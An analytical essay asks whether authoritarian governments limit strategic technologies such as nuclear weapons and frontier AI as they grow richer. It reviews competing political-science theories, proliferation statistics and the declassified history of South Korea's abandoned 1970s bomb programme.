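# Do authoritarian states limit their own strategic technologies once they grow richer, and can they be trusted to regulate them?

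## The argument for restraint after growth, and the theories that compete with it

A strategic technology is one that can shift military or political power between states, or between a state and its citizens. Nuclear and biological weapons are classic examples, and advanced artificial intelligence is the newest. Authoritarian states, whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and competitive elections, have built some of these technologies and given up others. South Korea's military-backed government dropped a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, while North Korea later built nuclear weapons.

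Some people think a non-democratic government becomes more cautious once it has raised living standards, because it then has more to lose from a catastrophe and less need to prove itself. If they are right, outsiders have some reason to rely on such governments to regulate dangerous technology, and that reason gets stronger as the governments get richer.

The question became pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The proposal depends on China. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), the analyst Kyle Chan noted that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have models nearly as powerful as the American ones. Amodei does not expect China to slow down unprompted. He warned, in a passage quoted in Zilan Qian's *Why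 the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if democracies slow by more than their current lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, expects the opposite. According to CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), he argued that even if the United States did not exist, Beijing would have reason not to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human ability across most tasks) "because they want to be in control".

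### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument for restraint after growth has no canonical statement. Its parts come from research on how autocracies justify their rule, from work on trade and nuclear policy, and from commentary on China. Put together, they run like this:

1. An authoritarian government keeps power by delivering rising living standards.
2. Growth gives that government more to lose.
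3. A dangerous technology threatens either growth or the government's control.
4. The government will therefore limit that technology.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from its premises to its conclusion. A government with a great deal to lose from an accident also has a great deal to lose from a rival that does not stop developing the technology, and the premises don't establish which risk will matter more to it. "Limit" is also ambiguous, since a government could forbid private firms to do work that its own laboratories continue. Protecting growth can also conflict with protecting political control. Open research networks help an economy but weaken a party's control over information, while a new weapon may strain the budget but make the rulers safer.

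Wealth may also not be what produces the caution. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, described signs of Chinese hesitation about AI in *China's biggest weakness on AI* (The Korea Times, 2026). A court ruled that a firm could not dismiss a worker just because it had automated his role. Regulators reportedly suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles after a mass robotaxi failure in Wuhan, and state media criticized companies that considered AI-driven layoffs. Frey attributes the hesitation to fear of unrest, since growth is slowing and public social spending is only around 10 percent of GDP, less than half the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If he is right, a richer China with a stronger safety net would adopt AI faster. His examples also all concern how firms use AI, not what the state develops.

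### Rule by results

Performance legitimacy is a claim to rule based on results such as growth and order. In *Politics of Legitimacy*, the sociologist Dingxin Zhao distinguishes it from ideological legitimacy, which comes from values the state upholds, and procedural legitimacy, which comes from accepted processes such as regular competitive elections. China is the usual example of performance legitimacy. According to RAND's *Political Legitimacy and the People's Liberation Army*, revolutionary prestige had lost its credibility there by the late 1970s, and Deng Xiaoping began to base the Party's authority on material benefits.

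However, governments seldom base their claim to rule on results alone. Von Soest and Grauvogel gathered country experts' assessments of 98 states for 1991 to 2010 and found that all the authoritarian regimes boasted of the welfare and security they provided. But closed regimes, which do not hold multiparty elections, relied mainly on identity, in the form of a founding myth, an ideology or the person of the leader. The premise about living standards is therefore at best partly true of closed regimes.

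Rulers can also change what counts as performance. *Redefining the correct view of performance*, by the Indian research group ORCA, says that China's leadership, facing slower growth and tighter budgets, now wants officials to show political loyalty, deliver social welfare and carry out long-term policies. Rulers can also display weapons as an achievement. *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements* (Nicola Leveringhaus, 2025) finds that under Xi Jinping the Party has raised the national, social and political value of nuclear weapons to an unprecedented level, and that its leaders take a sustained interest in commemorating the early weapons programme.

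A government that justifies its rule by the results it delivers would be expected to avoid any technology that could undo those results. This prediction is too weak to support the argument for restraint, because a missile force or a leading AI model can itself be one of those results.

### Trade, investment and the price of a bomb

The most developed theory of why growth-minded rulers hold back is Etel Solingen's, in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994). She studied "fence-sitters", states that had not fully committed to forgoing nuclear weapons, and asked whose support their rulers needed. Some rulers relied on exporters, large banks, skilled workers in export firms and the state agencies that manage money. Solingen later called such rulers and their supporters an internationalizing coalition, one that stays in power through growth based on trade and foreign investment. Other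 rulers relied on protected industries, state enterprises, the military-industrial complex and nationalist or religious movements, many of which stood to lose from an open economy.

Pursuing nuclear weapons hurts an internationalizing coalition much more than an inward-looking one. From the 1970s the United States, and then a wider group of nuclear suppliers, made it harder for a state with unclear nuclear intentions to get the foreign capital and technology that an internationalizing coalition depends on. Such a coalition also has domestic reasons to dislike a large weapons programme, which drains public money and strengthens the bureaucracies that resist economic reform. Solingen cites an estimate that an Indian weapons programme would have taken three-quarters of the outlay of a proposed five-year plan. Inward-looking rulers lose less abroad, and they gain more at home because the programme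 rewards their allies and gives them a national achievement to point to.

In this theory, wealth itself explains little. Solingen (2014) pointed out in *Domestic Coalitions, Internationalization, and War* that when South Korea's leader, Park Chung-hee, adopted an internationalizing strategy in 1963, the country's trade came to only about 20 percent of its output, not far from North Korea's level. The strategy came before most of the growth. Restraint should therefore appear when rulers begin to rely on foreign markets and money to stay in power, possibly long before the country is rich, and it should weaken if they stop. Export-led economies often do become rich, so it is easy to mistake the strategy's effect for an effect of wealth.

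The theory applies awkwardly to China. Solingen confined it to would-be and second-tier nuclear powers, and granted that security competition is almost enough to explain why the first five nuclear states, including China, built their weapons. She called her finding "a pattern, not an infallible rule" and gave China as an example of a country that could embrace the world economy while resisting other international rules. In 2014, about a decade ago, she judged that China's leaders had tied their political survival to the global economy, though they still faced inward-looking challengers inside the Party, the army and the state sector.

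Outsiders also have to penalize a lack of restraint. Solingen observed that importers of sophisticated computers might ignore their country's nuclear posture if it didn't affect what they could buy. No system of penalties comparable to the nuclear one yet applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Her theory therefore gives little reason to expect restraint there unless other states create an incentive for it.

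### Wealth, arms and democracy

Realists in international relations expect states to buy more weapons as they grow richer. Neorealism, the version that Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer defended, starts from the premise that no authority exists above states, so each must provide for its own security. Nuclear weapons are an effective way to do so. In this view, a state's decision to arm depends on whether it faces a serious threat and whether an ally will protect it, and hardly at all on its type of government.

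Solingen's main objection to this view is that insecurity is consistent with too many outcomes. Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa all had reason to fear attack and all gave up their programmes, whereas Brazil and Argentina, in a calmer region, developed weapons capabilities for more than two decades. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of her book *Nuclear Logics*, she adds that neorealists cannot specify in advance how large a threat must be before a state builds a bomb, so they are liable to judge a threat acute only after the state has tested one. The objection is strong for small and medium-sized states but much weaker for China, where Solingen herself attributes the original decision to build a bomb to security competition.

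Modernization theory holds that growth leads to restraint indirectly, by bringing democracy, which in turn brings restraint. Scholars dispute whether growth brings democracy. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi argued in 1997 that growth helps democracy last but does not bring it about, a conclusion that Boix and Stokes (2003) challenged. The economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors, in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, compared countries with their own past and found that non-democracies were no more likely to democratize when they were richer than usual. Daniel Treisman did find a strong link, but over 10 to 20 years, and he argued that it takes a disruption such as an economic crisis, a military defeat or a change of leader to trigger democratization. Debowicz (2025), in *Income and the eventual rise of democracy*, reviews other studies in which a fall in income makes democratization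 more likely, because people with less to lose are readier to rebel.

Strategic technology can also break the link. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* reports Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender's finding that autocracies are much less likely to become democratic as incomes rise if the ruler has advanced arms. Opening the economy doesn't guarantee restraint either. José Kaire's *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026) reports that human rights abuses increased in about half of all autocracies after they liberalized their economies. Kaire argues that party officials and officers fear a new business class will displace them, so the leader cracks down on outsiders to reassure them.

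The link from democracy to restraint is no firmer than the link from growth to democracy. Solingen reasoned that democracies might disarm together because elected leaders answer to the people who would suffer in a war, and because open institutions make their promises easier to believe, but then listed cases that don't fit. Democratic governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree on mutual denuclearization, while military dictatorships in Brazil and Argentina began nuclear cooperation in 1980. Even if both links held, a country would already be a democracy by the time it showed restraint, so modernization theory gives no grounds for trusting a government that grows rich and stays authoritarian.

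### Party control and "smart authoritarianism"

Whether its country is rich or poor, a ruling party may also limit a technology because it could become a rival source of power. Tegmark's remark about control relies on this idea. In September 2026, Brian Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* made a related case, based on an article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, who wanted faster lawmaking on AI and stronger legal responsibility for AI companies. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer, guessed that a Chinese developer whose AI agent hacked a government agency or stole state data "wouldn't fare very well". This is a believable reason for companies to be careful, but it doesn't limit what the Party or the army may build.

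Rulers must also believe in the danger before they act on it. Richard Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, wondered why a government that routinely censors video games has not tried to slow AI research. The likely reason, based on Chan's account, is that Beijing's rules reflect which dangers officials believe in. They worry about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that contradict the Party on Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and unrest that could topple the government. They worry less about superhuman AI because they and the companies think AI that can rapidly improve itself beyond human control is still a long way off.

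"Control" may also mean control by a single leader. In a personalist regime, where one leader dominates the party, the army and the security services, a new industry can make the leader less dependent on older allies. Kaire suggests that Chinese AI firms whose success depends on Xi could become an alternative base of support for him, though he says it is too early to know how far this goes. A leader in that position has a reason to promote a technology that others in the elite might prefer to contain.

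Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks rulers can avoid much of this conflict between growth and control. Samuel Huntington had described a "king's dilemma" in which a regime that keeps tight control stifles innovation but may fall if it loosens its grip. In Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025), Lind argued that China's leaders adapted by paying for education, letting scientists and businesspeople travel, tolerating private firms under party oversight, and replacing much open violence with selective and pre-emptive repression. In her account, rulers ease repression, up to a point, so that they can avoid restricting their engineers. China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025, and its government uses AI to improve the army's surveillance, command and autonomous systems.

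In *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, a review of Lind's book *Autocracy 2.0*, Nicholas Bequelin (2026) was not convinced that the balance is stable. Lind herself acknowledges that Xi's treatment of everything, including the economy, as a security matter has begun to produce the familiar problems of autocracies that stifle innovation. Bequelin also questioned whether "low-intensity repression" can describe a state whose crackdown in Xinjiang, according to the United Nations, may have amounted to crimes against humanity. If the balance fails, Chinese technology could slow down without anyone choosing to slow it, and foreigners could easily mistake the slowdown for caution.

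| Theory | Prediction for a country growing richer under authoritarian rule | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance legitimacy | Rulers avoid technologies that could wreck growth or order | Rulers accept serious risks to growth for the sake of a weapon |
| Internationalizing coalitions | Rulers who depend on trade and foreign investment give up weapons that would cost them both; wealth alone changes little | Trade-dependent rulers build the weapon and accept the penalties |
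| Realism | Wealth pays for more weapons, unless an ally protects the state or threats are slight | A threatened state without protection stops |
| Modernization | Growth brings democracy, and restraint follows | The government stops and stays authoritarian |
| Party control | Strict limits on private rivals, few on the state's own programmes unless rulers fear losing control of them | Rulers leave a private technology alone although they think it threatens them |
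| Smart authoritarianism | Rulers adjust repression and keep the technology advancing | Rulers halt a promising strategic technology for good |

### What counts as restraint

Testing these predictions requires a strict definition of self-restraint. Here it means a government's choice to stop, cap or slow a strategic technology of its own that it could have developed further. If a country lacks the engineers or materials for a bomb, we cannot infer its rulers' preferences from its not having one. Slow AI progress caused by a shortage of chips does not count as self-restraint either. Chan gives limited access to computing power as one reason Chinese AI companies think self-improving AI is far off.

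Imposed restraint is a limit that a government accepts because another state threatened a penalty or offered something in return. In practice it overlaps with self-restraint, because rulers anticipate penalties as well as respond to them. Solingen argues, against those who credit American pressure for the East Asian cases, that pressure and protection work on some governments and fail on others. Superpower commitments did not persuade North Korea or Pakistan to renounce nuclear weapons, and Egypt, Argentina and Brazil changed course without any superpower guarantee. Domestic politics therefore helps explain which governments yield. But a government that was ready to yield might still have carried on without outside pressure, and a forecast about AI has to account for that possibility.

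A halt to a nuclear weapons program is sometimes only a delay. A government can stop short of building a bomb but stay within reach of one by keeping enrichment and reprocessing, which make reactor fuel and can also make the material for nuclear weapons. A government with the same intention may also sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection. Solingen distinguishes formal from effective commitment to the treaty: Iraq ratified it without giving up its nuclear ambitions, and North Korea ratified it in 1985 and then refused full inspections.

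The court ruling and suspended licences that Frey describes show that Chinese authorities can regulate private firms and scientists when they want to. But they are poor evidence that the same authorities would restrain their own weapons laboratories. A government may even restrict private work in order to keep a technology for itself.

### Five questions for every case

1. Was the country richer when it stopped? The relevant figure is its income at the time of the decision, compared with its own past. If a government stopped while the country was poor, accumulated wealth cannot explain the choice, though the hope of wealth might.

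2. Who decided? The argument for restraint after growth needs a ruler who could have continued and chose not to. A ruler who gave way to a foreign threat is evidence about the threat, and a new government that closed its predecessor's programme may be evidence for modernization theory.

3. Whose activity did the limit cover? A rule for companies or university scientists supports the theory of party control at least as well as it supports any general caution about the technology.

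4. Could outsiders check? Verification is the means by which outsiders check that a state is keeping a promise. Without it, a real halt and a secret programme can look the same from abroad for years.

5. Did the limit last? A cap that disappears once the government can afford more was probably incapacity or delay. With AI, even a short lapse can be permanent in its effects: after a developer has released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, no government can call back the copies.

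## What the statistics show about wealth, type of government and nuclear programmes

South Korea's rulers gave up a nuclear weapons programme while their country was growing richer, but they also relied on American protection and foreign trade. One case cannot show which of these factors led to that decision, so political scientists have collected data on nearly every country since 1945 to look for traits associated with seeking a bomb. Their results are inconclusive about income per head but show a much clearer link between seeking a bomb and rule by a single dominant leader.

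### Early studies found little effect of democracy

*The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) divides the path to a nuclear weapon into three stages: exploring the option, actively pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. A government counts as exploring if, for example, it links nuclear research to a defence agency that would oversee weapons work. It counts as pursuing only if it launches an explicit effort to get a bomb. The study used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country will enter a stage for the first time in a given year. These estimates also use data from countries that never started a programme.

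Proliferation was strongly associated with the level of economic development, threats from abroad, the lack of a great-power security guarantee and low integration in the world economy. The link with low integration fits Solingen's theory that rulers who depend on foreign markets avoid nuclear weapons, but the causation could also run the other way, because sanctions over a nuclear programme reduce a country's trade. The link with development doesn't settle whether states limit their nuclear programmes as they grow richer, since it may only reflect that developed countries have the engineers and money to build a weapon.

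Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, used two stages instead, a weapons production programme and the possession of weapons. In the accompanying study, published in 2007, they concluded that democracy had a negligible effect on both. Singh and Way also found no clear effect of democracy. A 2011 review listed the finding that democracies and autocracies behave similarly as one of the field's few points of agreement.

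### Personalist regimes are the exception

In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) thought that earlier researchers had missed an effect by treating all dictatorships alike. A personalist leader has unusual reasons to want nuclear weapons. He often keeps his army weak because he fears a coup, which leaves him exposed to foreign attack. A nuclear programme offers protection and puts the new military power in the hands of scientists, who are less dangerous to him than generals. He also has few colleagues strong enough to object to the cost or the sanctions that may follow.

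Way and Weeks tested this idea on data from 1946 to 2009. They measured personalist rule with eight questions, such as whether high office depended on the leader's favour and whether he personally controlled the security forces. They used both Singh and Way's and Jo and Gartzke's dates for the pursuit of nuclear weapons, because the two teams disagree about several countries.

By Singh and Way's dates, personalist regimes pursued nuclear weapons in 7.0 percent of their years in power, compared with 2.1 percent for all other governments, including democracies, a ratio of 3.3. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7 percent, a ratio of 2.

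Way and Weeks also report larger numbers, which are easy to misread. In their most restrictive models, the odds of pursuing a bomb were 4.95 times as high for personalist regimes using one set of dates and 6.11 times as high using the other. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For rare events, the odds are almost the same as the chance itself, so the use of odds explains little of why these numbers are larger. A rate of 7.0 percent is about 3.3 times a rate of 2.1 percent, and the corresponding odds, 0.075 and 0.021, differ by a factor of about 3.5.

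Most of the gap arises because the models compare personalist regimes with governments that have the same number of land borders (a rough measure of exposure to threats), similar military and industrial resources, similar income per head and the same number of years since they last pursued a bomb. The models also exclude the smallest economies and most years after 2000.

An odds ratio of about 5 means the odds are about five times as high, but how much the chance rises depends on how high it already was. Suppose a government has a 1 percent chance of pursuing a bomb in a given year. Multiplying its odds by 4.95 raises that chance to about 4.8 percent. If a government already has a programme and a 95 percent chance of continuing it, the same multiplication raises the chance only to about 99 percent. The average difference across all countries is therefore smaller than the odds ratio suggests.

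A slow programme can also inflate the percentages, because every year of pursuit counts. On Singh and Way's dates, Libya pursued a bomb from 1970 to 2003 without getting one. Way and Weeks therefore ran a separate analysis of when programmes began. They estimated that, in any given year, a personalist regime was about 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely as another government to start one. The eight estimates rest on only 17 starts on one set of dates and 15 on the other. Four of them are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, a threshold meant to screen out results that chance could easily produce.

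The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The direction stayed the same when Way and Weeks removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya in turn, and when they used other measures of foreign threat. They reached the same main conclusion in the published version of *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014).

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, cites research finding that personalist dictators are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to get them. Way and Weeks expected this because the practices that protect such leaders from their officers also make the state less efficient.

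### Income per head: an uncertain result

Income per head had no statistically significant effect in any of Way and Weeks's models, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that wealth makes no difference.

In their first model with income, which uses Singh and Way's dates, the coefficient on income is 0.271, with a standard error of 0.353. Because the model uses the logarithm of income, doubling a country's income multiplies its odds of pursuit by 2 to the power of 0.271, or about 1.2. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from a 25 percent cut in the odds to almost a doubling. For a tenfold rise in income, it runs from a cut of about 60 percent to a ninefold increase. Higher income could therefore considerably reduce the odds of pursuit or considerably raise them. Across the four models of pursuit that include income, the estimate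 is positive twice and negative twice.

The models also assume that each doubling of income has the same effect at every income level. If countries become more likely to seek a bomb as they leave poverty and less likely once they are rich, such a model could average the two effects and show almost no effect. The estimates also draw heavily on differences between countries, whereas the argument for restraint after growth is about how a single country changes as it grows richer. Way and Weeks ran a version that compares countries only with their own past, but it left out income.

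Total resources are more clearly linked to the pursuit of nuclear weapons. In the first models that include income, each extra percentage point in a state's share of the world's military and industrial capability multiplies the odds of pursuit by about 1.7. The effect falls just short of statistical significance when Way and Weeks exclude the smallest economies. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) argues that total output is the better measure of what a government can spend on a bomb, because income per head measures a country's level of development. The distinction matters for China, which can have an enormous state budget despite a modest average income.

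In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) find that only very powerful states and weak states without a firm security guarantee decide that the bomb is essential to their security. Their explanation doesn't depend on income or type of government, but if they are right, growth that turns a middling state into a very powerful one could make it more interested in nuclear weapons.

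Most of this research explains why governments start programmes, but the argument about growth also requires an explanation of why they stop. A study by Jones modelled both. It found that nuclear latency, meaning the technical capacity to build a weapon, makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire one, but also more likely to give up a programme, because it could restart easily. Richer countries can more easily afford that capacity. So even if they did stop more often, it might be because they lose less by stopping, and a government that stops for that reason may well start again.

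### Democracies have built the bomb too

Way and Weeks also compared democracies with non-personalist autocracies, such as those run by a party leadership or a military junta. The autocracies had about 1.5 times the odds of pursuing a bomb using Singh and Way's dates, and 1.9 times using Jo and Gartzke's. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the two kinds of government could still differ, because the plausible range using Singh and Way's dates runs from about half the odds to nearly five times.

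Both sets of dates list ten countries that acquired nuclear weapons, five of them as democracies: the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. On Singh and Way's dates, those five and Australia were the only countries that began active pursuit as democracies, and only Australia did not succeed. Of the 13 countries that began under other kinds of government, eight had not succeeded by 2009. Some of the eight gave way to foreign pressure and others never mastered the technology, so their failure is not a sign of greater restraint. On the same dates, Argentina and Brazil began pursuing a bomb under military rule and continued until 1990, several years after civilian governments took over.

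Elected leaders can also gain from a bomb. Way and Weeks point to its popularity in India, Pakistan and France, and they cite work by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig that found more proliferation among democracies. But they also cite Steven Miller and Scott Sagan, who argue that democracies keep their promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty more reliably. There may be good reasons to distrust an authoritarian government with a dangerous technology, but they can't rest on the claim that democracies consistently avoid nuclear weapons.

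### Trade, and who keeps the rulers in power

Solingen thinks rulers' economic strategy matters more than whether they face elections. In *Mapping Internationalization* (2001), she classified 98 ruling coalitions in 19 states between 1948 and 1993 by the supporters they relied on. She identified three types: internationalizing coalitions, inward-looking "backlash" coalitions, and hybrids of the two.

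| Coalition | Trade as a share of GDP | Military spending as a share of GDP | International crises started per coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internationalizing | 88% | 4.6% | 0.11 |
| Hybrid | 52% | 7.6% | 0.94 |
| Backlash | 38% | 9.5% | 1.41 |

The gap in trade depends heavily on Singapore, a trading port whose coalition counts as internationalizing and which averaged 314 percent over 28 years. Without it, the internationalizing average falls to about 56 percent, close to the figure for hybrids. Solingen's tests on trade and military spending also treat each year as a separate observation. One year under a coalition usually resembles the next, so the tests overstate the amount of independent evidence.

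Changes within a country are more convincing evidence. After Anwar Sadat opened Egypt's economy in 1974, trade rose from 33 percent of output in 1973 to 61 percent in 1975, and military spending later fell steeply as a share of output. But Sadat was also moving towards peace with Israel, and peace alone would have allowed him to spend less.

Solingen discusses nuclear weapons through case histories and does not test her theory statistically. Comparing her classification of coalitions with Singh and Way's dates for nuclear programmes provides a rough test. India, Israel and Pakistan all acquired weapons under hybrid coalitions, and no internationalizing coalition in her sample acquired them. Egypt stopped pursuing them in 1974, the year of Sadat's economic opening. These cases fit her theory.

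South Korea fits less well because it pursued a bomb from 1970 to 1978, while Solingen classes its leader, Park Chung-hee, as internationalizing from 1964 to 1979. She describes the 1970s as a more inward-looking period, which might explain the programme, but she doesn't classify him differently for those years. Dependence on trade may do more to make a government abandon a programme than to stop it from starting one.

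Critics have questioned Solingen's treatment of alliances. Jing-dong Yuan, reviewing her book *Nuclear Logics*, argued that weak states facing serious threats have strong incentives to seek nuclear weapons, and suggested that she relied on a single cause. Solingen replied that Vietnam, Singapore, Chile and Jordan had all faced insecurity without an outside guarantee and had not turned to nuclear weapons. She also denied that she had left alliances out. In Japan, she wrote, the American alliance, the ruling party's growth strategy, public hostility to nuclear weapons and institutional limits all favoured restraint, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. This is a fair answer to the charge of relying on one cause, but it also means that we cannot tell from some of the best-known examples of growth with restraint what trade would have done without American protection.

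Another reviewer, Christopher Ford, doubted that the theory would hold in a future nuclear age. Solingen accepted that few social theories last forever and described how internationalizing states might still seek nuclear weapons. Their leaders might overplay nationalism, inward-looking rivals might replace them, or a global recession might ruin their strategy. Her sample does not include China, so it does not directly test whether trade has restrained Beijing.

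### Few programmes and disputed dates

These datasets contain less information about proliferation than their size suggests. Way and Weeks had almost 8,000 country-years of data, but no proliferation took place in most of them. PNNL, an American government laboratory, had the same problem when it built a forecasting model using Singh and Way's categories. It tested the model on past years because so few states are in any stage of proliferation at one time, and it acknowledged that the model was imperfectly calibrated.

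Researchers also disagree about which governments had a programme at all, as the dates that Way and Weeks set side by side show:

| Country | Active pursuit, Singh and Way (updated) | Weapons programme, Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1965–1974 | None |
| Iran | From 1985 | From 1974 |
| Libya | 1970–2003 | None |
| South Korea | 1970–1978 | 1972–1975 |
| Sweden | None (explored 1946–1969) | 1946–1969 |
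| Taiwan | 1967–1977 | 1976 |

Way and Weeks's main result holds on both sets of dates, which is a strength. But there are so few programme starts that reclassifying a handful of countries can noticeably change the size of an estimate.

Analysts also disagree about when a country has acquired nuclear weapons. Hymans, in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, explains that they traditionally used the country's first nuclear test but have increasingly used the point at which it has enough material for a weapon. India set off a nuclear device in 1974, yet both datasets date its acquisition to 1988. On Solingen's classification, a backlash coalition ruled India in 1974 and a hybrid one in 1988, so the choice of date changes which kind of coalition is counted as having acquired the weapons.

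### What the data cover for China

Way and Weeks drop a country from their main analysis once it has the bomb, so they include China only through 1963, when it was still very poor and led by Mao Zedong. Their index classes Mao as personalist and Jiang Zemin, who led the Party from 1989 to 2002, as non-personalist. Jiang's classification does not affect the main results, because they exclude China by then.

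One of their additional tests includes states that already have nuclear weapons and counts possessing them the same as pursuing them. Personalist rule still has a strong effect, but the test doesn't distinguish between a country with twenty warheads and one with thousands, so it can't show whether a richer China would limit its arsenal or enlarge it.

Xi Jinping took power in 2012, after the data end. Several China specialists, including the political scientist Susan Shirk, have since described his rule as a return to personalist leadership. If they are right, China has grown much richer while moving from a kind of autocracy that is statistically hard to distinguish from a democracy in its pursuit of nuclear weapons to the kind most likely to seek them. The finding is about countries seeking their first nuclear weapons, so applying it to the expansion of an arsenal or to advanced AI assumes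 that a dominant leader would have similar motives and freedom of action there.

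## South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates: nuclear limits in return for American protection and supplies

Statistics can show which governments tend to start nuclear weapons programmes, but seldom why a particular ruler stopped one. The evidence is better for South Korea and Taiwan because the United States has declassified much of its secret correspondence about both. Each had an authoritarian government, a fast-growing export economy and an American promise of help against a hostile neighbour, and each gave up work on a bomb under American pressure.

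Both countries seem at first to support the argument for restraint after growth. Solingen would expect their rulers to yield, because they stayed in power through exports and foreign capital. A simpler explanation is that they needed the United States to defend them and growth mattered little. When American protection weakens while trade keeps growing, the rulers should hold back if trade produced their restraint and return to the bomb if protection did.

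### Why Park Chung-hee wanted a bomb

Park Chung-hee, a general who took power in a coup in 1961, governed South Korea while its economy grew very fast. Income per head rose from about $280 in 1970 to about $830 in 1976, according to the World Bank. Much of that rise was inflation, but real output per head grew by roughly 60 percent over the same period.

Over the same period Park lost confidence in the United States. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, a collection of declassified records, cites research by Se Young Jang that treats this decision as a major catalyst for the nuclear programme. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, describe other shocks. North Korean commandos attacked Park's official residence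 in 1968, and he thought the American response to North Korea's provocations was weak. Nixon then opened relations with China without consulting him. In April 1975 Saigon fell, although the United States had spent years defending it.

The weapons programme, Project 890, grew in stages. According to a 1978 CIA report that Hayes and Moon examine, cabinet officials discussed nuclear weapons as early as 1969, and a lone physicist started on a design in 1972. Park authorized a full programme in late 1974. About fifty scientists and technicians worked on warheads, while a missile team had more than 250 people by mid-1976. The CIA found that Park alone had decided to proceed, after a vague briefing, and that nobody had written a study of the arguments for and against. Way and Weeks would expect a dominant leader to decide in this way.

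Growth made the programme easier to pay for. The CIA's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975) estimated that a programme with its own reactor would cost about $100 million a year, or 3 to 4 percent of projected government spending for 1975. A smaller programme, making one or two weapons a year, would cost about $200 million over a decade, when South Korea was already planning to spend about $1 billion a year on defence. The analysts considered technology a more serious obstacle than money and thought a device was at least ten years away, although an earlier American estimate had suggested 1980. They also noted that the country's industrial base had developed rapidly. Up to this point, South Korea behaved as realists predict, trying to arm itself as it grew richer and felt less protected.

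### How the Americans stopped the French plant

To make a plutonium bomb, South Korea needed a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. It arranged to buy one from France. Korean officials described the plant as a training facility, too small to matter for weapons. In October 1975 American officials told the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon, that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating".

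The United States had leverage over South Korea because the country's plans for growth relied on nuclear reactors, and foreign loans would pay for most of them. The government wanted to more than double its electricity capacity by the end of 1981, with nuclear plants providing 25 to 40 percent of its power, and it expected to save about $250 million a year on imported oil. In the summer of 1975 Lodal and Elliott, in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the French reprocessing plant could endanger a loan from the US government's Export-Import Bank for Kori-2, South Korea's second American-built power reactor. Congress was already treating cancellation of the French contract as a condition for such loans.

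Park's government at first refused to cancel the contract. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked it to do so, and the acting foreign minister rejected the request in September 1975 and again in October. Korean officials resented being treated differently from Japan, which was buying a much larger plant from France and had not yet ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea had ratified it in April 1975. Sneider replied that Japan did not border North Korea.

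By November each government suspected the other of bluffing. In *Korean Reprocessing*, a memorandum to Kissinger, Habib and Lord (1975) proposed warning the Koreans that they would lose $249 million in credits for Kori-2 and that the United States would not let them reprocess American fuel. The two officials explicitly left out any threat to the alliance. Kissinger approved a tougher line on 2 December, and in January 1976 Park ended the negotiations with France. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) reports that, according to South Korea's own diplomatic files, Park changed course in early 1976 because of American opposition.

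Stopping the weapons project itself took stronger pressure. Hayes and Moon write that the Americans directly told top South Korean officials that the programme threatened the alliance. Park suspended Project 890 in December 1976.

The threats worked partly because the other suppliers cooperated. A French official told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would accept cancellation if its company was compensated. Canada broke off talks about a research reactor of the kind India had used to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. It also obtained a veto over reprocessing fuel from its power reactors. Park ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely because Canada required it for a reactor sale. Habib and Lord acknowledged that the United States would have less influence if South Korea could buy its reactors elsewhere.

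Detection also mattered. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear Part II* (2017) credits Richard Lawless, a CIA officer in Seoul, with discovering the secret programme, which inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not find. The intelligence that first alerted Washington included Park's remark to Korean journalists that he had ordered bombs to be built by 1977.

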